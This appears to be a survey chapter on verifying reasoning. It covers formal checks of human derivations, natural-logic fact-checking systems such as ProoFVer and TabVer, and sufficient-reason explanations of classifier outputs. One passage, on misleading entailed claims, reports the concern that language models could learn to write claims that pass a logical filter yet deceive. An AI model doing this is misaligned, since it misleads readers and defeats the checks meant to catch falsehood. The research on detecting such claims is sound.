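In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) measured how often reasoning steps written by people meet the standard of formal entailment. They used P-FOLIO, a collection of reasoning problems in English whose premises and conclusions are also given as formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about some or all objects of a kind. People wrote the derivations in English and cited the premises or earlier steps that supported each step. Ansari and Liza kept 386 of the 871 problems that had a derivation. They excluded the rest, mostly because the dataset's own formulas did not entail the answer that the dataset gave as correct.

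The language model o3-mini translated each step's conclusion into a formula, with instructions not to correct any mistakes. The solver Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tested whether the cited premises could be true and the conclusion false. A step passed if this was impossible and the cited premises were consistent with each other. In one problem, two premises are that LG34 is a monitor in the lab and that all monitors in the lab are discounted. Together they entail that LG34 is discounted. A step that cited only the second premise for this conclusion would fail.

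Z3 checked 1,305 of the 1,514 steps, and 230 of those checked (17.6%) did not follow from the premises they cited. Most of the 209 unchecked steps had no usable translation. Ansari and Liza then tested each of the 230 failed steps against all the premises of its problem, and 191 followed. For example, one person concluded that some German politician had sat in two particular parliaments, but cited only the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both and omitted the premise that he was a German politician.

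The other 39 steps did not follow even from the full set of premises. Ansari and Liza examined them by hand and found three causes:

- Human reasoning (21 steps). One premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that both descriptions are false, when the premise guarantees only that at least one is.
- Translation (11 steps). The dataset's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a property that a program can have, but o3-mini used it as the name of an individual.
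- The dataset's formulas (7 steps). A premise in English describes Bob as a businessman, while its formula describes him only as a business person.

Only 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) reached the required conclusion with every translated step passing. Confirmed errors of reasoning account for just 1.6% of the checked steps, so the 52.3% doesn't measure how well people reason. A passing step isn't certain to be correct either, since the translation was faithful in 46 of 50 randomly sampled passing steps. The failure rates may also not apply to everyday explanations, which often leave premises unstated, whereas P-FOLIO's problems supply the premises their writers need. The main lesson for grading a model's derivation against a human one is that a mismatch may come from a flaw in the human derivation.

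### Claims that follow from true premises and still mislead

Even a sound derivation can leave a reader with a false belief. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the true premise is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. This entails that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. But people who hear "A or B" usually take both to be possible, and the premise gives no reason to expect higher tariffs for any other country. A system that checks only whether the claim follows from the evidence will still approve it.

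Their other examples work similarly. The premise formally entails "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", from which many readers will infer that a decrease would prevent the rise. The premise also entails that the rise is possible, which suggests that it may not happen. In each case the evidence entails the claim, but readers infer something further from it that the evidence does not support.

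Chan and colleagues propose, but do not test, having a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim. The system would then check each inference against the evidence and score the claim by the proportion that follow from the evidence. One weakness is that a single misleading inference among nine harmless ones would lower the score only to 0.9, even if it is the one that matters. They also expect that language models could learn to write claims that pass a logical filter and still deceive, so they don't think fact-checkers can dismiss such claims as artificial.

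One reply is to show people the derivation, since anyone who reads that the claim about "France or some other European countries" rests on a premise about France alone can see what is missing. Chan and colleagues answer that many users would not inspect it or would miss the problem. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with readers.

Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods but think it has less force when a claim is arithmetic. They cite VeriFin's results but mistakenly describe its 600 test questions as 600 incorrect claims. The language model in that test answered 92 of the questions incorrectly. Hall and colleagues report that VeriFin accepted none of these answers, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin was right in 92.2% of the cases it decided, and all its mistakes were rejections of correct answers.

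These results show that a solver can catch false arithmetic, but Chan and colleagues' objection is about true claims, and true arithmetic claims can mislead too. Kekatos and colleagues note that before anyone can derive a claim such as "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", someone has to decide which population, period, measure and version of the data it refers to. They found no formal method for deciding this. If the unemployment rate fell from 5% to 4.5%, the claim is true as a relative change, and a solver can confirm it from the two figures. But a reader who thinks the rate fell by ten percentage points will be badly wrong.

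## Fact-checking proofs in natural logic

A solver can check a derivation only after a person or program has translated its sentences into formulas, and the translation can be wrong even when the reasoning is right. Natural logic needs no such translation. It compares a claim with the evidence phrase by phrase, labels each pair of phrases with the relation between them, and derives the verdict from these labels.

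Natural logic goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, developed the version that fact-checking systems now use, partly because translating ordinary sentences into formal logic worked badly. One system that used first-order logic found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in an early test of textual entailment. Many inferences don't need a full translation. "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport", and a reader can see this just by knowing that deleting "valid" is safe there.

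### Seven relations between phrases

A phrase stands for a set. "Crow" stands for the set of all crows, a name stands for a set with one member, and a sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are the sets for two phrases, and $U$ is the set of everything under discussion. Neither $x$ nor $y$ is empty or equal to $U$.

| Relation | Definition | Example ($x$, $y$) |
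|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $x = y$ | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | $x \subset y$ | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | $x \supset y$ | European, French |
| Negation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y \neq U$ | cat, dog |
| Cover | $x \cap y \neq \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo |

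A natural logic operator is a label for one of these relations. In fact-checking, $x$ comes from the evidence and $y$ from the claim, so forward entailment means that the claim's phrase follows from the evidence's phrase. Negation and alternation both mean that the two phrases exclude each other, but negation also requires that everything fit one phrase or the other. "Human" and "nonhuman" are therefore related by negation, and "cat" and "dog" by alternation, since many things are neither.

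Deleting words also produces a relation. Deleting a modifier usually gives forward entailment, since every red car is a car. But a former student is not a student, so deleting "former" gives alternation. An alleged spy may or may not be a spy, so deleting "alleged" gives independence. Deleting "not" gives negation.

The relation between two phrases can differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them. All parrots are birds, and "some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk". All carp are fish, but "no fish talk" entails "no carp talk", and not the reverse. Inside "no" or "not", forward and reverse entailment swap, as do alternation and cover, while the other three relations stay the same. This adjustment is called projection.

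### From operators to a verdict

A proof in natural logic turns the evidence into the claim one phrase at a time, so it has to combine the relations between phrases. "Fish" excludes "human", and "nonhuman" is the negation of "human", so all fish are nonhuman. Other combinations don't determine a single relation. "Cat" excludes "dog", and "dog" excludes both "Siamese cat" and "parrot", yet some cats are Siamese cats and none are parrots. MacCartney and Manning found that 17 of the 49 combinations of two relations are indeterminate in this way. Their program treats the result of all 17 as independence, the least informative relation.

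In *NaturalLI*, Angeli and Manning (2014) reduced the table of combinations to a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them as it reads a sequence of symbols. Here the symbols are operators and the three states are the possible verdicts. The automaton starts in "supported", because a sentence supports itself, and its state after the last operator is the verdict.

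| Operator | From "supported" | From "refuted" | From "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| Forward entailment | supported | not enough information | not enough information |
| Reverse entailment | not enough information | refuted | not enough information |
| Negation | refuted | supported | not enough information |
| Alternation | refuted | not enough information | not enough information |
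| Cover | not enough information | supported | not enough information |
| Independence | not enough information | not enough information | not enough information |

The entries follow from the definitions of the relations. For example, evidence that rules out "dog" also rules out "poodle", so reverse entailment keeps a refuted claim refuted. But evidence that rules out "poodle" does not rule out "dog", so forward entailment changes "refuted" to "not enough information". No operator changes "not enough information" to anything else.

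*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) illustrates refutation with the phrases "short story" and "novel". Suppose the claim is "*The Trial* is a short story by Kafka" and the evidence is "*The Trial* is a novel by Franz Kafka".

| Evidence | Claim | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trial* | *The Trial* | equivalence | supported |
| is a novel | is a short story | alternation | refuted |
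| by Franz Kafka | by Kafka | equivalence | refuted |

The operator in the middle row is alternation because no work is both a novel and a short story, and some works, such as plays, are neither. The operator supplies the premise that no novel is a short story, which is missing from the evidence. A reader who doubts the verdict can see which premise to dispute.

Now suppose the claim contains a double negation, "The treaty is not invalid", and the evidence is "The treaty is valid".

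| Evidence | Claim | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty | The treaty | equivalence | supported |
| is | is not | negation | refuted |
| valid | invalid | negation | supported |

After the middle row, the edited sentence is "The treaty is not valid", which the evidence refutes. Replacing "valid" with "invalid" reverses the meaning again, and the automaton returns to "supported". Two alternations would have led to "not enough information", so the verdict can depend on whether a pair of phrases is a negation or an alternation.

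An example that Angeli and Manning take from MacCartney shows why projection matters. The evidence is "Stimpy is a cat" and the claim is "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" is an alternation, which leads to "refuted", and inserting "not" leads back to "supported". Replacing "dog" with "poodle" would normally be reverse entailment, but "not" turns it into forward entailment, so the claim remains supported.

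Inserting "not" first and then replacing "cat" with "poodle" gives the same result, but this order requires the cover relation, because alternation becomes cover inside "not". The fact-checking systems described below label cover as independence, on the grounds that cover is rare, so they would reach "not enough information" with this order. To get the right verdict, they would have to treat "is a cat" and "is not a poodle" as a single pair related by forward entailment. The verdict can therefore depend on how a system divides sentences into phrases.

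### How ProoFVer writes a proof

ProoFVer uses a language model, BART, to write proofs for the claims in FEVER. The model receives a claim and five retrieved sentences and writes a series of triples, each made up of a claim phrase, an evidence phrase and an operator. At each point, the program restricts what the model can write:

1. In the claim phrase, the model can only copy the next words of the claim. It decides where the phrase ends.
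2. In the evidence phrase, it can start at any word of the evidence and must then copy the words that follow. It can also leave the claim phrase without a counterpart.
3. After the evidence phrase, it can write only an operator.

The model then continues from the next word of the claim until it has used every word. It can't invent evidence or skip part of the claim, but it can pair the wrong phrases or choose the wrong operator. The automaton computes the verdict from the operators alone, which is why Krishna and colleagues call the proofs faithful by construction.

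For the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually", ProoFVer paired "feeds" with "attracting" and labelled their relation as independence. All the other phrases matched, so the verdict was "not enough information". This proof explains the verdict well because it shows which part of the claim the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

Because FEVER has no reference proofs, Krishna and colleagues wrote a program to construct them for its 145,449 training claims:

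1. The program splits the claim into phrases and aligns each with the most similar phrase in the evidence. If nothing is similar enough, the claim phrase has no counterpart. When the evidence comes from two Wikipedia pages, the program inserts the linked phrase that connects them.
2. Rules and databases supply operators. Identical phrases are equivalent, and an extra negation word gives negation. A paraphrase database and WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words, cover many other pairs. Wikidata, a database of facts about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, covers names. Two names for the same thing are equivalent, and two members of the same category, such as the films *Rashomon* and *Inception*, are alternatives.
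3. Where a pair still lacks an operator, the program tries all six and keeps the sequences that lead the automaton to the known verdict.
4. Usually two sequences remain. The program chooses between them using records of how annotators altered the original Wikipedia fact to write the claim, and without this information accuracy drops to 58%.

The resulting proofs always reach the correct verdict, because the program selects them for that. Nothing ensures that every operator in them is correct.

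### Accuracy and robustness

ProoFVer gave the correct verdict on 79.25% of FEVER's test claims, compared with 75.96% for CorefBERT, a neural classifier that used the same retrieval method. With a better retriever, ProoFVer reached 79.47%, the highest accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard at the time, but a classifier with that retriever reached 79.16%. Writing a proof therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it improved accuracy very little when both systems used the better retriever.

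The difference was much larger on Symmetric FEVER, a set of counterfactual examples that exposes systems which guess the verdict from the wording of the claim without using the evidence. ProoFVer scored 81.70% there and CorefBERT, the next best, 68.49%. This advantage shrank to less than a point when Krishna and colleagues trained the systems further on 708 examples of the same kind. However, the extra training lowered CorefBERT's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims from 88.26% to 78.79%, while ProoFVer's fell only from 89.07% to 86.41%. (These scores are higher than the test results because the systems received the correct evidence.)

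Krishna and colleagues also measured how often superfluous evidence changes a verdict. Once a system has enough evidence to support or refute a claim, further sentences that merely resemble the claim should not change its verdict. Such sentences changed ProoFVer's verdict for 6.21% of claims, compared with 10.27% for CorefBERT and 12.35% for another classifier, KGAT. With the better retriever, the figures were 5.73% for ProoFVer and 9.36% for the competing classifier.

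ProoFVer also handled combined evidence better than a variant that wrote a separate proof for each evidence sentence and took a majority vote. On the 1,960 development claims that need several evidence sentences, ProoFVer was right 67.45% of the time and the variant 60.1%.

### "Neither ... nor", "mistakenly" and date ranges

Krishna and colleagues give three examples of claims that ProoFVer should have refuted but did not.

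| Claim | Evidence | Main operators | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psych* is neither a drama nor comedy | *Psych* is a comedy drama | negation, negation | supported |
| "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh | It is a single by DJ Fresh | forward entailment | supported |
| North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time | It existed from 1945 to 1976 | alternation, alternation | not enough information |

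In the *Psych* example, ProoFVer pairs "neither a drama" with "drama" and "nor comedy" with "comedy". Each pair looks like a negation, and the automaton treats the two as a double negation in which one cancels the other, although "neither ... nor" makes two separate denials. Projection would not fix the proof. "A drama and a comedy" and "not a drama but a comedy" exclude each other, but a news programme fits neither description, so the correct operator for the whole sentence is alternation. The second denial is also an alternation, and two alternations lead to "not enough information".

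The error about "Hot Right Now" comes from a wrong operator. ProoFVer labelled "is a single by" as entailing "is mistakenly attributed", and it assigns the same operators when "mistakenly" is absent from the claim. The automaton then worked correctly from a false premise. This kind of mistake is easy to find because a reader can see from the pair of phrases that the entailment does not hold.

The claim about North Vietnam gets both dates wrong, and each error is an alternation. A claim with two mistakes can therefore get a milder verdict than a claim with one. ProoFVer also compares each year separately and does not represent the period between them, so it could not determine whether one range of dates falls within another.

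Even a claim with one mistake may not be refuted if its phrases come in the wrong order. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ortegal, a district in Spain, had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000 in 2018. The evidence lists four municipalities with a total population of 12,238. "Three municipalities" is therefore an alternation, which moves the automaton to "refuted". The correct statement about the population is a forward entailment, which then moves it from "refuted" to "not enough information". If the claim gave the population first, the automaton would end in "refuted". Natural logic does not require left-to-right order, but these systems follow it for convenience.

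To address this, Aly and Vlachos split the claim into simpler claims and run the automaton on each. The whole claim is refuted if any part is refuted, and supported if every part is supported. In one run, this raised accuracy from 66.3% to 72.0%. It should also help with the claims about *Psych* and North Vietnam, because "*Psych* is not a drama" and "North Vietnam existed from 1934" can each be refuted separately, but it would not help with "mistakenly". Splitting also adds a step that needs checking, and Kekatos and colleagues found no formal criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

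Another remedy is to compare longer phrases, but this leaves more of the reasoning unexplained. For example, "Not all birds fly" entails "Some birds do not fly". A natural logic proof can show this by pairing "not all" with "some do not" and labelling them equivalent. But the whole inference is then in the label, so the proof does not help a reader who doesn't already see why the two sentences mean the same thing.

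### Operators from yes-or-no questions

Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, replaced ProoFVer's automatically constructed training proofs with hand-written proofs for just 32 claims. Their system builds a proof from yes-or-no questions instead of writing it in one pass. It prompts a language model with a question for each operator, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other, or whether one excludes the other. It then selects the operator with the most confident "yes", or independence if every answer is "no".

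QA-NatVer also divides the claim in several ways, merging up to four neighbouring phrases. In one example, the claim is that someone "was incapable of writing" and the evidence is "She also wrote four books". Pairing "was incapable" with "She also wrote four", and "of writing" with "books", gives two uninformative comparisons. When the phrases are merged, the evidence clearly negates the claim. The system chooses among the possible proofs using a score that combines its confidence in the operators with the language model's prediction for the whole claim.

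With 32 training claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with the stronger Flan-T5 model. ProoFVer reached only 36.2% with the same 32 claims, little better than guessing among three verdicts. With its full training set, it reached 78.5%. On Symmetric FEVER, QA-NatVer with Flan-T5 scored 85.8%, compared with 82.1% for the fully trained ProoFVer. A multilingual version of QA-NatVer scored 61.0% on Danish claims without any Danish training proofs, while the fully trained ProoFVer scored 56.9% on machine translations of the same claims.

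Aly and colleagues also asked people to judge 114 operators, taken from both systems' proofs for 20 claims on which the systems gave the same verdict. The judges accepted 87.8% of QA-NatVer's operators but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. ProoFVer failed to label identical phrases, such as "Highway" and "Highway", as equivalent 16.3% of the time, while QA-NatVer always labeled them correctly.

The sample is small, but the result is striking because the fully trained ProoFVer gets more verdicts right. Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts from its noisy training proofs. That would fit how the training program filled gaps, by trying operators until the verdict came out right. So the accuracy of the verdicts is a poor guide to the quality of the proofs.

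### Tables and arithmetic

The relations of natural logic don't cover counting or addition, so a proof cannot compare "three municipalities" with a table that lists the municipalities without stating how many there are. TabVer adds the missing calculation by having a language model write a question about part of the claim, extract the relevant numbers from the table, and choose a function, such as count, sum, difference, average or comparison. The program restricts the model to listed functions and to numbers that occur in the table.

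The calculation for Ortegal's population is 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238. The proof pairs this result with "larger than 12,000" using the forward entailment operator, and pairs the count of four with "three municipalities" using the alternation operator.

To assign operators to numbers, Aly and Vlachos treat each number phrase as a set of acceptable values. "About a hundred goals", for example, includes 99 and 101. A bare number usually means exactly that number, so "2 goals" and "5 goals" exclude each other. But in "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus", most people take "2" to mean "at least 2". People also round, so in casual conversation they are more likely to accept "100 goals" for a player who scored 101 than "101 goals" for a player who scored 100.

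TabVer learns these readings from only 64 annotated claims, and it still accepts too many wrong numbers. Aly and Vlachos took claims that each system had correctly judged to be supported and added 1 to numbers in them. The annotation rules required an exact match, so the altered claims were wrong. TabVer still judged 36.3% of them to be supported, compared with 57.7% and 63.4% for two other systems.

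On claims about tables from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, TabVer scored 71.4%. A fine-tuned classifier built on the same language model that wrote TabVer's questions and answers scored 68.0%, and Binder, which translates claims into database queries, scored 62.7%. Always answering "refuted" would score 61.7%, so these results are less impressive than they look. On TabFact, which has tidier tables, TabVer scored 65.6% and Binder 65.1%, far below the 82.1% of a classifier trained on TabFact's 92,283 training claims.

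One advantage of a proof in natural logic over a database query is that it must account for every phrase of the claim. In one example, Binder's query checked that a company was a major stakeholder but not in which firm, so it would have returned the same answer if the claim had named a different firm. Natural logic also has a verdict for "not enough information", which Binder can give only when its query fails to run.

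### Proofs without training examples

Writing even 32 proofs by hand requires an annotator who knows natural logic. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) removes this requirement with Zero-NatVer, which uses a general-purpose language model, Llama3-8B, for every step except the automaton.

The model first splits the claim into phrases. At each point it can only copy the next word or start a new line, so it cannot change the wording. It then finds the matching evidence for each phrase and writes a short comment on whether the evidence supports or refutes it. Finally, it answers ten yes-or-no questions for each candidate operator. The program averages the answers, giving more weight to more confident ones.

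The comments are necessary because isolated phrases can lose their context. Consider the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, when the evidence dates the first to 1837 and the second to 1836. The phrase "was published before" matches a passage containing both dates, but someone who saw only the phrase and the passage could not tell which book was supposed to have come first. The model writes the comment with the full claim in view, and notes there that the evidence refutes the phrase. The program then considers only operators compatible with that judgement.

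Removing the comments lowered performance by an average of 6.78 percentage points across four English datasets, more than any other change that Strong and colleagues tested. But the finished proof omits the comments, so the reader sees the operator without the judgement that narrowed the choice.

### Comparison with direct prompting

Strong and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B for a verdict directly, without a proof. The table shows the accuracy of both methods in per cent.

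| Dataset | Claims | Zero-NatVer | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | climate | 51.12 | 58.58 |
| SciFact | science | 58.33 | 57.00 |
| PubHealth | public health | 70.01 | 78.18 |
| HoVer | several Wikipedia facts combined | 60.27 | 57.00 |
| DanFEVER | Danish | 62.55 | 61.70 |
| CHEF | Chinese | 53.20 | 24.04 |
| Unified-FC | Arabic | 57.35 | 63.98 |
| RU22Fact | Russian and Ukrainian | 86.57 | 87.95 |

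Zero-NatVer and direct prompting each did better on four of the eight datasets. Zero-NatVer has the higher average, 62.4% against 61.1%, but only because direct prompting did worse than random guessing on the Chinese dataset, probably due to a problem with the prompt or the model's Chinese. On the other seven datasets, direct prompting averaged 66.3% and Zero-NatVer 63.7%. Strong and colleagues caution that Llama3 may have seen some of the datasets during training, which would inflate the results for direct prompting. Zero-NatVer's results could be inflated too, though it never asks the model for a verdict on the whole claim.

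All these scores come from an earlier generation of models. Zero-NatVer's accuracy on SciFact ranged from 41.67% with Llama2-7B to 60.33% with Llama2-70B, so it would probably score higher with a current model. Direct prompting probably would too, and the results on Llama3-8B do not show which would gain more.

Research on fact-checking with natural logic seems to have slowed since then. Kekatos and colleagues' survey covers work up to the end of August 2026, and the latest natural-logic systems it describes are TabVer and Zero-NatVer, both from 2024. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed newer ones. They report that most work since 2023 combines neural networks with other symbolic methods, such as programs and solvers. They also suggest using natural logic for a new task, deciding whether a claim is equivalent to one that fact-checkers have already examined. Current systems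 routinely do this without a formal criterion for when two claims match.

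## Premises that suffice for a classifier's output

In a natural logic proof, a neural network produces the operators, and the proof doesn't explain why it produced those ones. A derivation of a model's own output needs premises that describe the model. In principle, we can write such premises for any trained classifier, because it is a fixed function from inputs to labels. We can express the function as a logical formula, add the feature values of a particular input, and find which of these values, together with the formula, are enough to entail the output.

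### A loan application

Suppose a bank's model considers four yes-or-no features of an application:

- $C$: the applicant has a clean repayment record.
- $S$: the applicant has a steady income.
- $G$: the applicant has a guarantor.
- $H$: the applicant owns a home.

Its formula is

$$A \leftrightarrow C \land (S \lor (G \land H)),$$

where $A$ means that the model outputs "approve". Otherwise it outputs "refuse". In words, the model approves applicants with a clean record who also have either a steady income or both a guarantor and a home.

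One applicant owns a home but has no clean record, no steady income and no guarantor, so the model outputs "refuse". The formula and the four values together entail this output, but the formula also entails it with fewer values. The lack of a clean record is enough by itself. The lack of both a steady income and a guarantor is also enough, because the model then refuses whether or not the record is clean.

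### Sufficient reasons and smallest changes

Let $F$ be the set of all possible inputs, $\kappa(x)$ the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and $v$ a particular input with the label $c$. A set of features $X$ is sufficient for the output if

$$\forall x \in F:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

In other words, every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ gets the label $c$. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. The refusal has two sufficient reasons, $\{C\}$ and $\{S, G\}$. The second has more features, but it still counts because neither $S$ nor $G$ is sufficient alone. This applies the test of non-redundancy by loss of entailment to the feature values, while the model's formula remains a premise.

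Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced such sets in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) and called them prime-implicant explanations. They first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, which makes the explanations easier to compute but can be very large. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead translated the model into constraints and queried a solver. Their method applies to any model that a solver can represent, including small neural networks. They called the sets "abductive explanations", and Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" in 2020.

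The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a smallest change that can flip the output, also called a contrastive explanation. A set of features $Y$ can flip the output if

$$\exists x \in F:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \land \kappa(x) \neq c,$$

and it is a smallest change if no proper subset of it can do the same. For the refused applicant, the smallest changes are $\{C, S\}$ and $\{C, G\}$. A clean record and a steady income would lead to approval, and so would a clean record and a guarantor, since the applicant already owns a home.

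Each sufficient reason shares a feature with each smallest change. If one did not, we could make the change without altering the reason's values, and the output would flip even though those values guarantee it. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every smallest change is sufficient, because the output cannot flip without altering a feature in the set. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every smallest change, and the smallest changes are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason. This is called hitting-set duality, and programs use it to list all explanations of either kind. In the loan example, $C$ is in both smallest changes, so it is a sufficient reason by itself. A set without $C$ must include $S$ to share a feature with the first change and $G$ to share one with the second.

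### Finding a sufficient reason

The simplest algorithm starts with all the feature values and tries to drop them one at a time. For each feature, it uses a solver to check whether the model could output "approve" if only the other remaining values stayed fixed. If it couldn't, the feature is unnecessary and the algorithm drops it.

| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Can the model approve? | Result |
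|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | no $S$, no $G$, $H$ | no | drop $C$ |
| $S$ | no $G$, $H$ | yes, with $C$ and $S$ | keep $S$ |
| $G$ | no $S$, $H$ | yes, with $C$ and $G$ | keep $G$ |
| $H$ | no $S$, no $G$ | no | drop $H$ |

The algorithm returns $\{S, G\}$ after four queries, one for each feature. It never has to reconsider a feature it kept, because dropping others later only allows more inputs, so the counterexample remains. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it tries $H$, $G$, $S$ and $C$ in that order, it drops the first three and returns $\{C\}$.

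We can now write out a derivation of the refusal from the first result:

1. The model outputs "approve" if the applicant has a clean record and has either a steady income or both a guarantor and a home. Otherwise it outputs "refuse". (premise, from the model)
2. The applicant has no steady income. (premise, from the input)
3. The applicant has no guarantor. (premise, from the input)
4. The applicant does not have both a guarantor and a home. (from 3)
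5. The applicant has neither a steady income nor both a guarantor and a home. (from 2 and 4)
6. The model outputs "refuse". (from 1 and 5)

This derivation has the form Hempel and Oppenheim required, with the model's formula as the general law and the applicant's circumstances as the particular conditions. It establishes what the model outputs, but not whether the applicant would repay the loan.

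### Counterfactuals that cover more than one input

A smallest change guarantees only that some input with the changed features gets a different label. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define explanations with a stronger guarantee. These specify which features to change, what values to give them, and which other features must keep their original values. Every input that meets these conditions gets a different label, whatever values its remaining features take.

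To compute one, their algorithm first finds a smallest change and an input that shows its effect. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new output that contains all the changed features. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that such a reason always exists. Any other features in that reason must stay as they were.

In the loan example, a clean record and a steady income guarantee approval whether or not the applicant has a guarantor or a home. A clean record and a guarantor are enough only if the applicant keeps the home. Selling the home could therefore prevent approval, even though the home is in neither of the sufficient reasons for the refusal.

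Ignatiev and colleagues computed these explanations for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. The average time was 2.1 seconds for ensembles of decision trees and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks, and the median explanation changed a single feature. An alternative that lists every input with the fewest changes failed to finish within five minutes for 428 of the tree-ensemble predictions. The explanations generalised further for the tree ensembles, where on average 58.3% of the features were free to take any value, than for the networks, where the average was 17.4%. For 21.8% of the network predictions, no feature was free, so the explanation covered one input.

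### How hard the computation is

A decision tree tests features one at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a label. A program can check whether a set of features is sufficient by following every branch that agrees with the fixed values and seeing whether they all end in the same label. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the deletion algorithm is fast. Finding a sufficient reason with the fewest features is harder. Barceló, Monet and colleagues showed in 2020 that this problem is NP-hard even for a single tree, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, proved that a polynomial number of solver calls is enough for decision trees and a broader class of logical circuits.

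In a tree ensemble, the label depends on the combined scores of many trees. Checking each tree separately doesn't work, because the branches that would change the total may require incompatible feature values. Even checking sufficiency is therefore hard in the worst case, though it can be quick in practice. For ensembles with 50 trees per class, Ignatiev and colleagues took 1.5 seconds on average to find a sufficient reason.

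Neural networks are hard for a similar reason. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations of these two cases across neurons. The networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment had hidden layers of only 16 and 8 neurons, and finding a sufficient reason took 0.24 seconds on average.

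For larger networks, researchers weaken the guarantee by letting the features outside the reason vary only within a small radius $\epsilon$ of their original values, instead of over their whole range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the network with a smaller one by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network produces ranges that contain the original network's outputs, so a set that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails on the smaller network, the program searches for a counterexample in the original and, if it finds none, splits some of the merged neurons again. This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits (MNIST), from 1,838 to 1,180 seconds for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs (GTSRB).

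*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dropping many pixels at once. This is risky because some features can be dropped individually but not together, as with $C$ and $S$ in the full set of values in the loan example. FAME calculates an upper bound on how much dropping each pixel could help a rival label, and drops a group only if the predicted label would stay ahead even with the group's bounds added up. The bounds can overestimate the effect of dropping pixels, so the final set may include unnecessary ones.

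Boumazouza and colleagues applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a network with shortcut connections between layers, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main stage took about 32 minutes per image and dropped an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving 548. But they report an average of 241 dropped pixels for the whole procedure. Later steps can only drop more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images.

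| Network | Weights in largest layer | Radius | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, tabular data | at most 960 | whole range | 0.24 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, MNIST | 156,800 | 0.01 | 122 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, GTSRB | 589,824 | 0.01 | 10,235 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,194,304 | 0.001 | 1,180 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 102,400 | 0.008 | 1,935 s |

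The times come from different machines, and the last one is for sets that may not be minimal. The table still shows that network size is only part of the difficulty. Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is by far the largest, but they gave it the smallest radius because its predictions were not very robust.

### Many reasons for one output

The refusal has two sufficient reasons, and a bank that gives only one can mislead the applicant. Someone who hears only about income and guarantors might obtain both, apply again, and be refused again because of the repayment record.

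One reply is to report all the reasons and summarise them. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives each feature a weight equal to the proportion of sufficient reasons that contain it. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey consider this unbiased because it does not depend on which reason an algorithm finds first. In the loan example, $C$, $S$ and $G$ each have weight 1/2 and $H$ has weight 0. The weights correctly show that the home is irrelevant to the refusal, but they hide that $C$ is sufficient alone while neither $S$ nor $G$ is.

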